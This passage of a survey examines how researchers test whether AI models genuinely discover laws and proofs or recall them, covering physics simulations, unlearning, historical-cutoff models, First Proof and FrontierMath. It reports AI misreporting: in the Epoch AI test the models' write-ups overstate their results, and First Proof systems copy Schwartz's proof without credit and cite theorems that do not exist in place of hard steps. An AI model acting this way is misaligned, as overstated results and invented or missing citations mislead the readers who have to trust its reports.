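On the real Beer–Lambert task, all 14 models recovered the published formula and none recovered the full hidden law. Across the wider set of problems, models recovered the published formula in 92% of attempts where all of them had recalled it and in 61% where none had. They recovered the full law in 12% to 13% of attempts whether or not they had recalled the published formula. Memory therefore helps a model recover the published formula, which scores 0.5, but seems to do little to help it recover the full law,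 which scores 1.

GPT-6 found the full law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of the unrecalled ones, while GPT-4o-mini never found it. GPT-6 also averages 72.5 points out of 100 for recovered structure, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.5. Better memory can't explain this lead, because the two models recall about the same share of published formulas (33.9% for GPT-6 and 34.7% for GPT-5.5).

Knowing the published formula might even make a complete submission less likely. Of the submissions that contained the published formula, roughly one in seven was complete on the problems that every model recalled, compared with about one in five on those that no model recalled. But the recalled group has only 11 problems, and their hidden laws may have been harder. Some failures have nothing to do with memory. In a task about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the hidden law was exponential growth on top of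 a constant level. GPT-5.5 fitted that form to its measurements and then submitted a quadratic.

Nor does a full score always mean that memory played no part. For the refractive index $n$ of crystals at wavelength $\lambda$, the hidden law was

$$n^2 = A + \frac{B}{\lambda^2 - C} + D\lambda^2$$

GPT-5.5 recovered the altered formula completely. But optics handbooks already give formulas of this form for several crystals, including beta barium borate, and the model's code labelled it as Sellmeier's formula with an infrared term before fitting it. A judge that selects for plausibility will sometimes choose an alteration that specialists already use. Zheng and colleagues had complained that earlier tests traded realism against resistance to memorisation, and that trade-off remains.

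### Worlds unlike our own

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, point out that tests like NewtonBench give away much of the problem's structure, whereas real breakthroughs often involve finding out which quantities matter. They built 22 simulated worlds with stranger physics, such as extra dimensions, invisible particles or a force that keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. The model releases test particles, receives noisy records of how they moved, and then submits a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. To pass, the program's squared error must be below a tenth of the natural spread of the tracks, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another AI model grades it against an expert's list of criteria.

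In May 2026 the best of 11 models passed about half the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover something hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Newer models may do better. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which a model has to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that may leave out some of the real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. When the simulator left something out, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting.

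A model biased toward finding a trick may also report strange physics where there is none. To check for this, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a simulated room with ordinary mechanics, three balls and a grey tile that does nothing, along with 14 other scenes that each change one law. Every test of this kind should have such a control.

Success in an artificial world is good evidence that a model can infer an unfamiliar law from data, provided the law really is unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence that the model can do research, because the tester guarantees that a compact law exists and experiments take almost no time or effort. Wiemann and colleagues also warn the model at the start that the physics may differ from ours, a warning that physicists in 1900 did not get.

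Failure on these tests is also hard to interpret. The tests deliberately make the literature useless, but much research combines published results. The Google agent that settled Erdős problem 652 did so by combining published theorems, an ability it could not show in an artificial world. Huang and colleagues also ran their models at medium effort for at most 30 turns. Questions from actual physics research would let models use the literature, but would also bring back the risk of contamination.

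### Taking away the names

An easier test keeps the law and hides what it is about. Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-ACES* on ODEBench, a collection of 63 systems of equations that describe how quantities change over time. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B the data, told it how well its best equation so far had done, and had it propose improvements for 100 rounds. It recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly. They then replaced the variable names with labels like $x_0$ and $x_1$ and removed every word specific to a particular science. With the same data, the model recovered 2.

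Most of the 17 successes therefore depended on the names, but a scientist would use the names too. An ecologist told that $x_0$ counts hares and $x_1$ counts lynxes would immediately write down the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey and predators, but would struggle with two unlabelled columns of numbers. So the drop from 17 to 2 reflects both recall of particular equations and a general understanding of how such systems behave. *PhysGym*, a set of interactive physics problems, could help separate the two, because researchers can vary how much background the model gets on a problem and see when it starts to succeed.

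Qwen3-32B did far better as part of Abhyankar and colleagues' full method, still without names. The model only suggested which operations, such as sines or products, an equation might contain. A conventional program fitted equations limited to those operations, and the method then chose new measurements where the candidate equations' predictions differed most. On average, the full method recovered the right form for 69.2% of the equations in a system. But a rival method with the same fitting program and no language model reached 62.3%, so the fitting and the choice of data probably account for most of the success.

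Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, apply the same idea to discoveries that people explain in words. They rewrite landmark findings as puzzles without the field's terms and have models reconstruct the solution. A model that knows the finding may still recognise it.

### Erasing a theorem

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing the knowledge itself from the model. Unlearning techniques make a trained model lose something it has learned. Developers mainly want them for removing private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. One technique runs training in reverse, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. Yang proposes using unlearning as a scientific test, but has not yet run the experiment.

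The tester picks a known result $T$, such as a theorem of moderate difficulty, and lists what Yang calls its forget-closure, $\mathcal{F}(T)$. This contains every statement and proof of $T$, paraphrases of them, the lemmas that lead to $T$, and longer chains of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. The tester makes the model unlearn all of this and checks that it is gone. The model is then given axioms and basic tools from outside $\mathcal{F}(T)$ and must prove $T$, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof. If the model succeeds and nothing has leaked, it has derived the theorem rather than recalled it.

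The condition about leaks is the hard one to meet. Unlearning often only suppresses knowledge: the model stops stating a fact but recovers it after a little more training or a suggestive prompt. Models can also rebuild an erased fact from related ones. A model with such leftover knowledge would pass the test, and its recall would look like discovery. As an invented example, suppose unlearning leaves a usable trace of 10% of the theorems, and the model can truly re-derive 5% of the rest. It then proves 14.5% of the theorems, and about two thirds of its proofs come from the traces.

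The tester can also erase too much. A theorem follows from the axioms, so erasing everything that implies it would mean erasing them too. Yang exempts the axioms, but someone still has to decide which of the lemmas in between to erase, and the difficulty of the test depends on those decisions. A model might also fail because the unlearning procedure had damaged its ability to do algebra. Yang would check for damage by testing the model on unrelated subjects, but damage to neighbouring mathematics matters more and would be harder to distinguish from successful unlearning.

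A prompt can also restore the removed knowledge. Another of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a text without going back to earlier letters. It uses a precomputed table, called the prefix function, that records where the word repeats its own beginning. Yang suggests that the model might derive the algorithm by reasoning about prefix functions, but a prompt that mentioned them would give back much of what the tester had just removed.

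### Models that have read nothing modern

Training a new model without the knowledge avoids the problem of leftover traces, at least in principle. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how this could work. Developers submit the design of a system and the procedure for training it. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and supplies a dataset with everything known up to that time and nothing later. The system can train on this dataset and consult it during the test, in which it tries to make the breakthrough itself. If the developers don't learn the target in advance, they can't tailor the system to it.

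Relativity is the usual target of these experiments. According to gentic.news' *The 1911 Test* (2026), the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The website Mentat describes another version, in which a system with a cutoff before 1905 must discover special relativity, and quotes Hassabis as saying current systems "clearly can't" do it.

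The cutoff date determines how much is left to discover. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the model would start with part of what it needed for general relativity. A cutoff just before 1905 has a similar problem. As Wiemann and colleagues note, Hendrik Lorentz's transformation equations came before Einstein recognised that they follow from one principle, the constancy of the speed of light. A model that wrote down the equations could be recalling Lorentz, so a judge would have to check whether it had identified the principle.

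The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried the idea on a small scale. Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) and learned from roughly 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* Hla then gave the model the experimental results of the period. According to Mentat, the model concluded at one point that light must consist of separate pieces, which sounds like quantum theory, but it also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers".

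Even in the good answer, the model may have been repeating an old idea that later came back into favour, because Newton had argued in 1704 that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books still discussed the theory. It would also help to know how many answers Hla sampled, which is one of the figures Tao wants every announcement to include.

Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Alec Radford, David Duvenaud, Nick Levine and their team trained it on English text published before 1931. It cannot be used to test whether a model could discover relativity, because both of Einstein's theories had been in print for years by then. It would suit tests of later discoveries, such as the neutron in 1932 or nuclear fission in 1938. The team gave it programming tests, which its training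 text could hardly have prepared it for, and compared it with a "modern twin".

Later knowledge can leak into these models' training data too, since an old book may survive in an edition with a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give the wrong date. Experimenters can also leak knowledge when they select puzzling measurements for a model to explain, because they already know which of the period's many puzzles turned out to matter.

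If a small model with clean training data arrived at relativity, that would be very strong evidence of discovery, but failure would show much less because the model is so limited. Hla's 22 billion tokens are around one percent or less of what a large modern model is trained on, and a model of that size would be no use for frontier physics even if it were trained on modern textbooks. Comparison with a modern twin can help show whether a failure comes from the old text or the model's small size. But nobody can produce more text from before 1905, so nobody can train a historical model on the scale of today's leading ones.

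### Reinventing a recent method

A model's training cutoff allows a similar test at full scale. Testers can wait for people to discover something after the cutoff, then see whether the model can find it too. The research group Epoch AI did this with a recent method for training AI models and published the outcome in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models would have reached 43 and 40.4. This measure is fair because a model could have matched the human gain with a different idea. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

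Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so the improvement may reflect memory, greater ability or both. They still did not fully solve the task, so knowing of the method was not enough to reproduce its full benefit. One training method is also a small sample of AI research, and this one cannot test invention in models that already know of it.

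## Tests on solved but unpublished mathematics

Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it. Until then, the problem is an unusually good test for an AI model. No model can have read the solution, because it exists only in the author's files. The problem is also known to have a solution, whereas an open problem that a model fails to solve may not have one. And the author knows roughly how long the solution took to find.

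*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a public test. Eleven mathematicians took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They argue that leading models have become so good at searching the literature and translating a question from one form to another that these skills are hard to separate from solving problems. The project ran three batches in 2026, the last two under much tighter rules than the first.

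### An open trial in February

The organisers published the first ten questions with encrypted answers and released the answers on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try any system, with web search allowed, and nobody enforced rules about human help.

Counts of the solved problems differed. The Sociable reported that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, of which two were correct. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that all the models together had solved "maybe eight" and also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some of the better results came from companies' unreleased systems. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and it concedes that the process was not as clean as a controlled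 evaluation should be.

Choosing among attempts can raise a score a great deal. If a model is right 30% of the time, an expert who can recognise a right answer will find at least one in five independent attempts 83% of the time. The news service of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much the AI had done alone.

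### How the second batch worked

For the next batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves and had experts grade every answer. Between March and May, mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert checked each proof. The contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard the problem was. They agreed not to work for AI companies until the end of September.

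They also agreed to discuss their problems with AI systems only under zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep what the user types. In February, Google had kept the organisers' test chats for three days and OpenAI for 30, even with data sharing switched off. Under the new arrangement, the contributors gave their problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, and versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with half an hour for each attempt. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers finally chose.

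The test covered four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. The others were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. These three are harnesses, programs that split up the work and call a model many times. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to work on them without further human contact.

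Thirty experts then met at Harvard to referee the answers, with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger replacing the systems' names. Two or three experts read each answer. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review. A correct and comprehensible solution got at least "minor revisions" however bad its citations were, so a pass shows only that the mathematics was right or nearly so.

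The four systems submitted 39 answers rather than 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6. ProofCouncil gave passing answers to six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and Momus to one. Together, the systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. Nature called the test the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

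The contributors' estimates of difficulty, where they gave a length of time, turned out to be a poor guide to what the systems could do:

| Problem | Time it took, or would take | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
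| 5, random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved Problem 6 at a cost of 11 dollars. Its proof followed the same general strategy as the human proof, though a referee complained that it had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". So knowing how hard a problem was for people helps less than one might hope.

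Problem 7 asks whether a certain space, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word, can always be shrunk to a point. The question is easy, but a system could hardly have answered it from memory, because the definition of the space appears to be completely new. Its inventors spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found a counterexample.

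### A borrowed proof

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz. In 2025 he published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide to make a Möbius band, which you form by giving the strip a half-twist and joining its ends. The question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a strip divided into triangles and allowed a different kind of map into space, which shortens each triangle's edge on the strip's border and lengthens its other two edges. The task was to prove that $\sqrt{3}$ is still the limit.

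The published theorem does not cover maps of this kind, so a model had to either find its own proof or recognise that Schwartz's paper was relevant, understand the argument and adapt it. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years.

ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all passed, and all reused Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, using its terms ("T-patterns", "bends") and even its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Moonshot used the same labels and cited two older authors on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background to the second half of its proof, although the first half followed it closely. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a person who submitted work like this would have been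 flagged for plagiarism.

The labels are about the best possible evidence of copying, because nothing in the mathematics requires the names B and T. They show that the paper had reached the systems, either in training or during the test, when the harnesses could fetch some papers. But the systems also did some work of their own, so the solution is part recall and part discovery. The models used for screening had failed to transfer the argument in half an hour. ProofCouncil also showed that ratios just above $\sqrt{3}$ are possible by building a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

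Problem 1 was harder to judge. The Moonshot and ChatGPT solutions resembled an existing technique of the logician Daniel Turetsky, but neither mentioned it. The referees thought it reasonably likely that the systems had drawn on Turetsky's work, partly because the title of one of the relevant papers shares keywords with the problem. They could not be sure, because several people can arrive at the same technique and the solutions had no labels that would have revealed the source.

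### A different route

Problem 5 concerns a randomly jostled string, held at zero at both ends, which gets an upward push wherever its height is zero. Its height $u$ satisfies

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + \delta_0(u) + \dot W$$

where $\dot W$ is random noise and $\delta_0(u)$ is the push, infinitely concentrated at height zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti had proved that it can't. In the statement they registered beforehand, Mattingly listed several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, and explained that the push is too irregular for them. The three had used a newer method that looks at the string's behaviour over very long times.

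ProofCouncil first used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool for controlling the sum of many small random contributions, to show that the pushes are only a small disturbance. This estimate let it use Girsanov's theorem to compare the string with an ordinary one that gets no pushes, and the rest of the argument was classical. The human proof also relied on a sewing lemma, but in a different way. ProofCouncil's proof established something stronger along the way, because its conclusion about the string's distribution holds after any finite time. All three referees were impressed and rated the proof essentially flawless.

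This looks like recombination at a high level. Every tool was already known, and the achievement was getting a classical approach to work where specialists had thought it would not. Readers could see that the argument was not the authors' own without any screening or secrecy, but secrecy does guarantee that the model had not read their answer and rephrased it.

Still, a different route is weak evidence of a new idea. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that human and AI proofs rely on, in five runs with three models. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and a gap between AI and human proofs was more likely to appear when the proofs were more complex. If AI proofs generally take a different route, an unfamiliar one may reflect the model's usual style more than originality. There is better evidence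 for the Problem 5 proof, which gave a stronger result and which referees who knew the field found novel.

On Problem 3, ProofCouncil missed the main human idea but still found something that appeared to be new. The problem concerns a weighted sum of coin flips, where each flip is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. It asks for which $p$ this sum is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. The human contributors had noticed a link to a conjecture almost 40 years old and used it to settle every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil did not notice the link but proved the inequality for some individual values, including $p = 2/k$ for whole numbers $k$ of at least 6, which the referees thought was new. It passed with this partial answer. The human answer was also partial and covered different cases.

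### References to theorems that do not exist

Problem 2 shows that a solution's bibliography, a natural place to look for what a model has used, can leave out the most important source. It can also list sources that do not support the proof at all.

On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper older than the concept. Both models appeared to be recalling material that did not exist. Someone who judged by appearances would have mistaken the wrong answer on Problem 4 for a sign of contamination.

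False references also took the place of proofs for the hardest steps. In several submissions, the referees found routine details worked out at length, followed by a claim that the crucial point follows from "standard arguments" or from a cited paper that doesn't contain it. On Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a supposedly published lemma that, with one small change, would imply a form of an open conjecture.

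### Nine out of ten in October

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems: GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt, new versions of ProofCouncil, and three newcomers. Anthropic supplied Siege, a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5. An academic team built MerLean on OpenAI models. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

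The systems ran between 2 and 5 October, again for up to 24 hours and without human input. Thirty experts then scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that the correctness scale runs from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, and that a score of 0.5 or higher counts as correct.

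The negative scores give a system a reason to stay silent when it doubts its answer. In a simplified version, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability $p$ expects to score

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

| System | Correct answers out of 10 |
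|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that used Astra as its base model, got two more problems right than Astra did alone, at about 52 times the price. A harness does not always help, since MerLean also used Astra and got three fewer right than the model did with a single prompt.

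In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost $117 for five passes and ProofCouncil about $3,200 for six. First Proof says that both improved by two problems, but for ProofCouncil this is true only if Problem 6, where the service failed, is counted. The comparison is rough in any case, because the problems, the page limit and the scoring had all changed in between.

The referees judged the citations adequate in 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's, so at least 3 of Astra's 7 correct solutions gave too little credit to earlier work. That is better than in June, but readers still have to find out for themselves where the ideas came from.

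Humanize's submissions all contained major errors, although the run cost about 2,000 dollars. The reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it about ten months behind, while Epoch AI had measured a gap of roughly four months on general tests in May. One possible reason is that training on similar problems accounts for more of open-weight models' scores on public tests. But the batch included only one such system, so a poor harness could explain the result just as well.

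Three of the five systems, including GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil, could search the web. Jiang and colleagues gave the same ten problems to their own harness, Ansatz, which used GPT-6 Astra with no web access. It solved eight within the time limit and a ninth after they lifted it. This suggests that Astra can prove most of these results without searching the web. But another AI model graded the answers by comparing the final statements with the published ones, and nobody refereed the proofs.

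### What screening removes

Screening a problem with AI models before the test can catch a solution the author overlooked. In the second batch, it eliminated two candidates. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model found a reference that quickly led to the answer for the other. Without screening, both could have entered the test as unpublished problems, and a model that looked up the answers would have received credit for solving them.

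However, the screening only catches what the screening models can find and use. A proof closely related to Problem 2 had appeared in a leading journal, but the problem passed the screening because no model managed to adapt that proof in half an hour. Schwartz had designed the problem with this in mind. A mathematician might well want a test to include such cases, since adapting proofs to new settings is a large part of research, but solving them is weaker evidence of a new idea.

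Choosing problems that certain models failed to solve also biases the test against those models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate problems are easy for a model and half are hard, and that it solves 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If the organisers try each problem once and drop those the model solves, only 18% of the remaining problems are easy. On a second attempt, the model would solve 23% of the remaining problems.

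The real effect was probably smaller. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of candidate questions at about 20, and the organisers say they discarded only two at screening. They chose the final ten for balance between fields, places and levels of difficulty. But the effect was not equal for all models. The organisers had used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the base model of Momus, to screen the problems, but not GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention. Momus also had technical faults during its run. Its single pass is therefore weak evidence of how the two models compare.

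### Ten problems and thirty experts

Ten problems give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. If the problems were a random sample, a score of 7 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a score of 9 with anything above about 55%. The difference between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could therefore easily be luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference between Astra and Humanize, because Humanize's score of 0 suggests a true rate below about 31%.

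More problems would be hard to find. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, and each can be used only once. When Jiang and colleagues ran Ansatz on the second batch in September, the human solutions had been public for three months. They blocked web access, but that does not rule out recall. Their ten passes, one of them for a partial result, are therefore weaker evidence of discovery than the same score would have been in June.

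Refereeing also takes a lot of work. Three experts may need days for a difficult proof, and the referees of one submission to Problem 8 spent a long time trying to fill a gap themselves. AI models could take over some of this work, but they review their own work too leniently. In one version of Ansatz, the AI agents that proposed intermediate claims also reviewed them, and they rejected 3 out of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then read 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, after which one of the ten problems no longer counted as solved.

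### FrontierMath's private problems

A test needs no referees if a computer can check every answer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes several hundred such problems, which Epoch AI collected from more than 60 mathematicians and keeps private. Epoch now sorts them into four tiers of difficulty. Each answer is a large whole number or another exact mathematical object, such as a matrix or a formula, and a short program checks whether the model's answer is correct. The problems are meant to leave less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics.

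When the test appeared in November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of it, a figure now long out of date. Because grading costs almost nothing, Epoch can run every new model on the same problems and follow progress over years, which is not possible with First Proof. Several hundred problems also give a far more precise score than First Proof's ten. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, so even a solver who made no mistakes would not get full marks.

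An answer without a proof reveals less about how the model reached it. A model may compute small cases, find a pattern and extrapolate correctly without being able to justify the result. If it borrowed its method line by line from a paper, as the systems did on Problem 2, a program that checks a number will not detect this.

OpenAI also has access to many of these otherwise private problems. It commissioned and owns 300 of them, and it has the statements and solutions for almost all of those, except for 50 solutions that Epoch held back. Its models might therefore have trained on the answers, which other developers have never seen. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that short, checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results.

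If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems whose solutions the company had than on the 50 whose solutions were withheld, memory would be a likely reason. But a score near one half on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a modest advantage would not show up. OpenAI also has the statements of the 50 problems and could have had somebody solve them. None of this shows that OpenAI used the solutions it had or obtained the others, but outsiders have to trust the company that it did not, which they do not have to do with First Proof.

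### Questions from new papers

RealMath automatically collects theorems from papers that appear on the preprint server arXiv after a model's training cutoff and turns them into questions with a short numerical or symbolic answer, so it needs neither private problems nor referees. The questions are public and are meant to be replaced with newer ones from time to time. ArXivMath and LemmaBench also take their material from new arXiv papers.

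This produces many more questions than First Proof's method, but with weaker guarantees that the answers were unavailable to the model. By the time a paper appears, its authors may have described the result in talks, in a thesis or in an earlier paper, any of which could be in the training data. The First Proof contributors searched for overlooked solutions, but nobody has done so here. A model with a search engine can also find the paper itself. RealMath favours fields such as probability and statistics, because it needs theorems with a definite answer and these are common there.

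### From a lemma to the frontier

Most of the first batch's questions were lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger works. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that AI systems could not then handle the main results of those works, and that the five-page limit reflected the same weakness. The later limits of 8 and 12 pages allow longer arguments, but every problem is still known to have a proof that fits in a small part of a research paper, which is not the case for most problems at the frontier.

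The wording of a question can give away more than that. Problems 2, 4, 6 and 10 of the second batch stated exactly what to prove. Researchers often have to find out first whether a statement is true, which can itself be hard. On Problem 1, the systems had to decide whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. One does, but Momus set out to prove that none does.

Abouzaid and colleagues note that it also takes considerable effort to recognise which lemma a large project needs. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which became possible only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for them. In Problem 7, the novelty was the definition, which the systems were given. The organisers have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether AI can come up with good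 definitions or conjectures.

Success on a fresh lemma is good evidence that a model can prove things it has not read, including results that would take a strong specialist a working week or sometimes several months. The same model may still fail on questions that specialists have tried and failed to answer. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems at an average cost of 3.60 dollars per problem. A pre-release version settled only 2 of the 68 open Erdős conjectures on which Adamczewski and Bloom tested it. Its unsuccessful attempts typically cost more than 540 dollars each, because they had underestimated the model's price.

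## Tests on open mathematical problems

A problem listed as open has no published solution for a model to reproduce, unless the list is wrong. A correct solution also adds something to mathematics, and most people want to know whether models can do that. Unlike with First Proof's lemmas, nobody knows whether an open problem's statement is true or whether a proof is within reach.

When companies announce that their models have solved open problems, they rarely say how many others the models failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Benchmark makers can supply the denominator by fixing the problems in advance, giving every model the same budget and reporting the failures.

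Tests on open problems have to grade answers without an answer key. Some use only problems where a computer program can check a proposed answer. Others require a formal proof in Lean or have reviewers read an ordinary proof. The grading method largely determines which parts of mathematics a test can cover and how much weight a pass deserves.

### Answers that a program can check

Some open problems have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. A Latin square of order 10 is a ten-by-ten grid in which every row and every column contains each digit once. Two of them are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Nobody knows whether three Latin squares of this size can all be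 orthogonal to one another. A program could check a proposed trio almost instantly, because it only has to look at 300 pairs of digits, but there are far too many grids to try them all.

Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems from such questions. It released a pilot set of 14 in early 2026 and had expanded it to 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and a three-member editorial board reviews how notable they are. The tier definitions below come from Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the examples come from Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot.

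| Tier | What it means | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and two independent teams have worked on it | A graph that improves a bound on a Ramsey number |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this calibre regularly | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | Most people in a broad area, such as number theory, would learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group $M_{23}$ |
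| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians in any area would want to know about it | An algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

Each problem comes with its own checking program, or verifier. For the polynomial problem, the verifier can determine conclusively whether an answer is correct. For a construction that should work for every whole number, it can only run the model's algorithm on a selection of numbers, so a pass is strong evidence but not proof. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on related problems with known solutions, but this does not catch every fault. In July it removed the knot problem and one other because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

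Some of the problems probably have no solution. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. Other problems may have a solution that is too large to check. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable in the form the test requires. If the true share were 30%, a perfect solver could solve only 35 of the 50. Failure on any one problem is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability, though a long run of failures at one tier would be stronger evidence.

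Epoch reports results as a list of solved problems, without percentage scores, and retires a problem once anyone solves it. Even when a problem has no earlier solution to recall, it can be hard to tell who had the decisive idea and whom to credit. In August 2026 Epoch AI recorded the $M_{23}$ problem as solved by humans, although the team had used AI and one member thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later, Epoch provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher had reported that solution and credited three people and Claude. In September Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and moved several problems into that category.

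### The first solved problem

The first problem in the set to be solved concerned hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a collection of points with "edges", each of which can contain any number of points. For any selection of edges, one can count the points that lie in exactly one of them. $H(n)$ is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in some edge and this count is at most $n$ for every selection.

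Take three points $a$, $b$ and $c$ with the edges $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. Either edge alone gives a count of 2. Both together also give 2, because $a$ now lies in two chosen edges and drops out. So $H(2)$ is at least 3. The best general construction gave $H(n) \ge k_n$, where $k_1 = 1$ and

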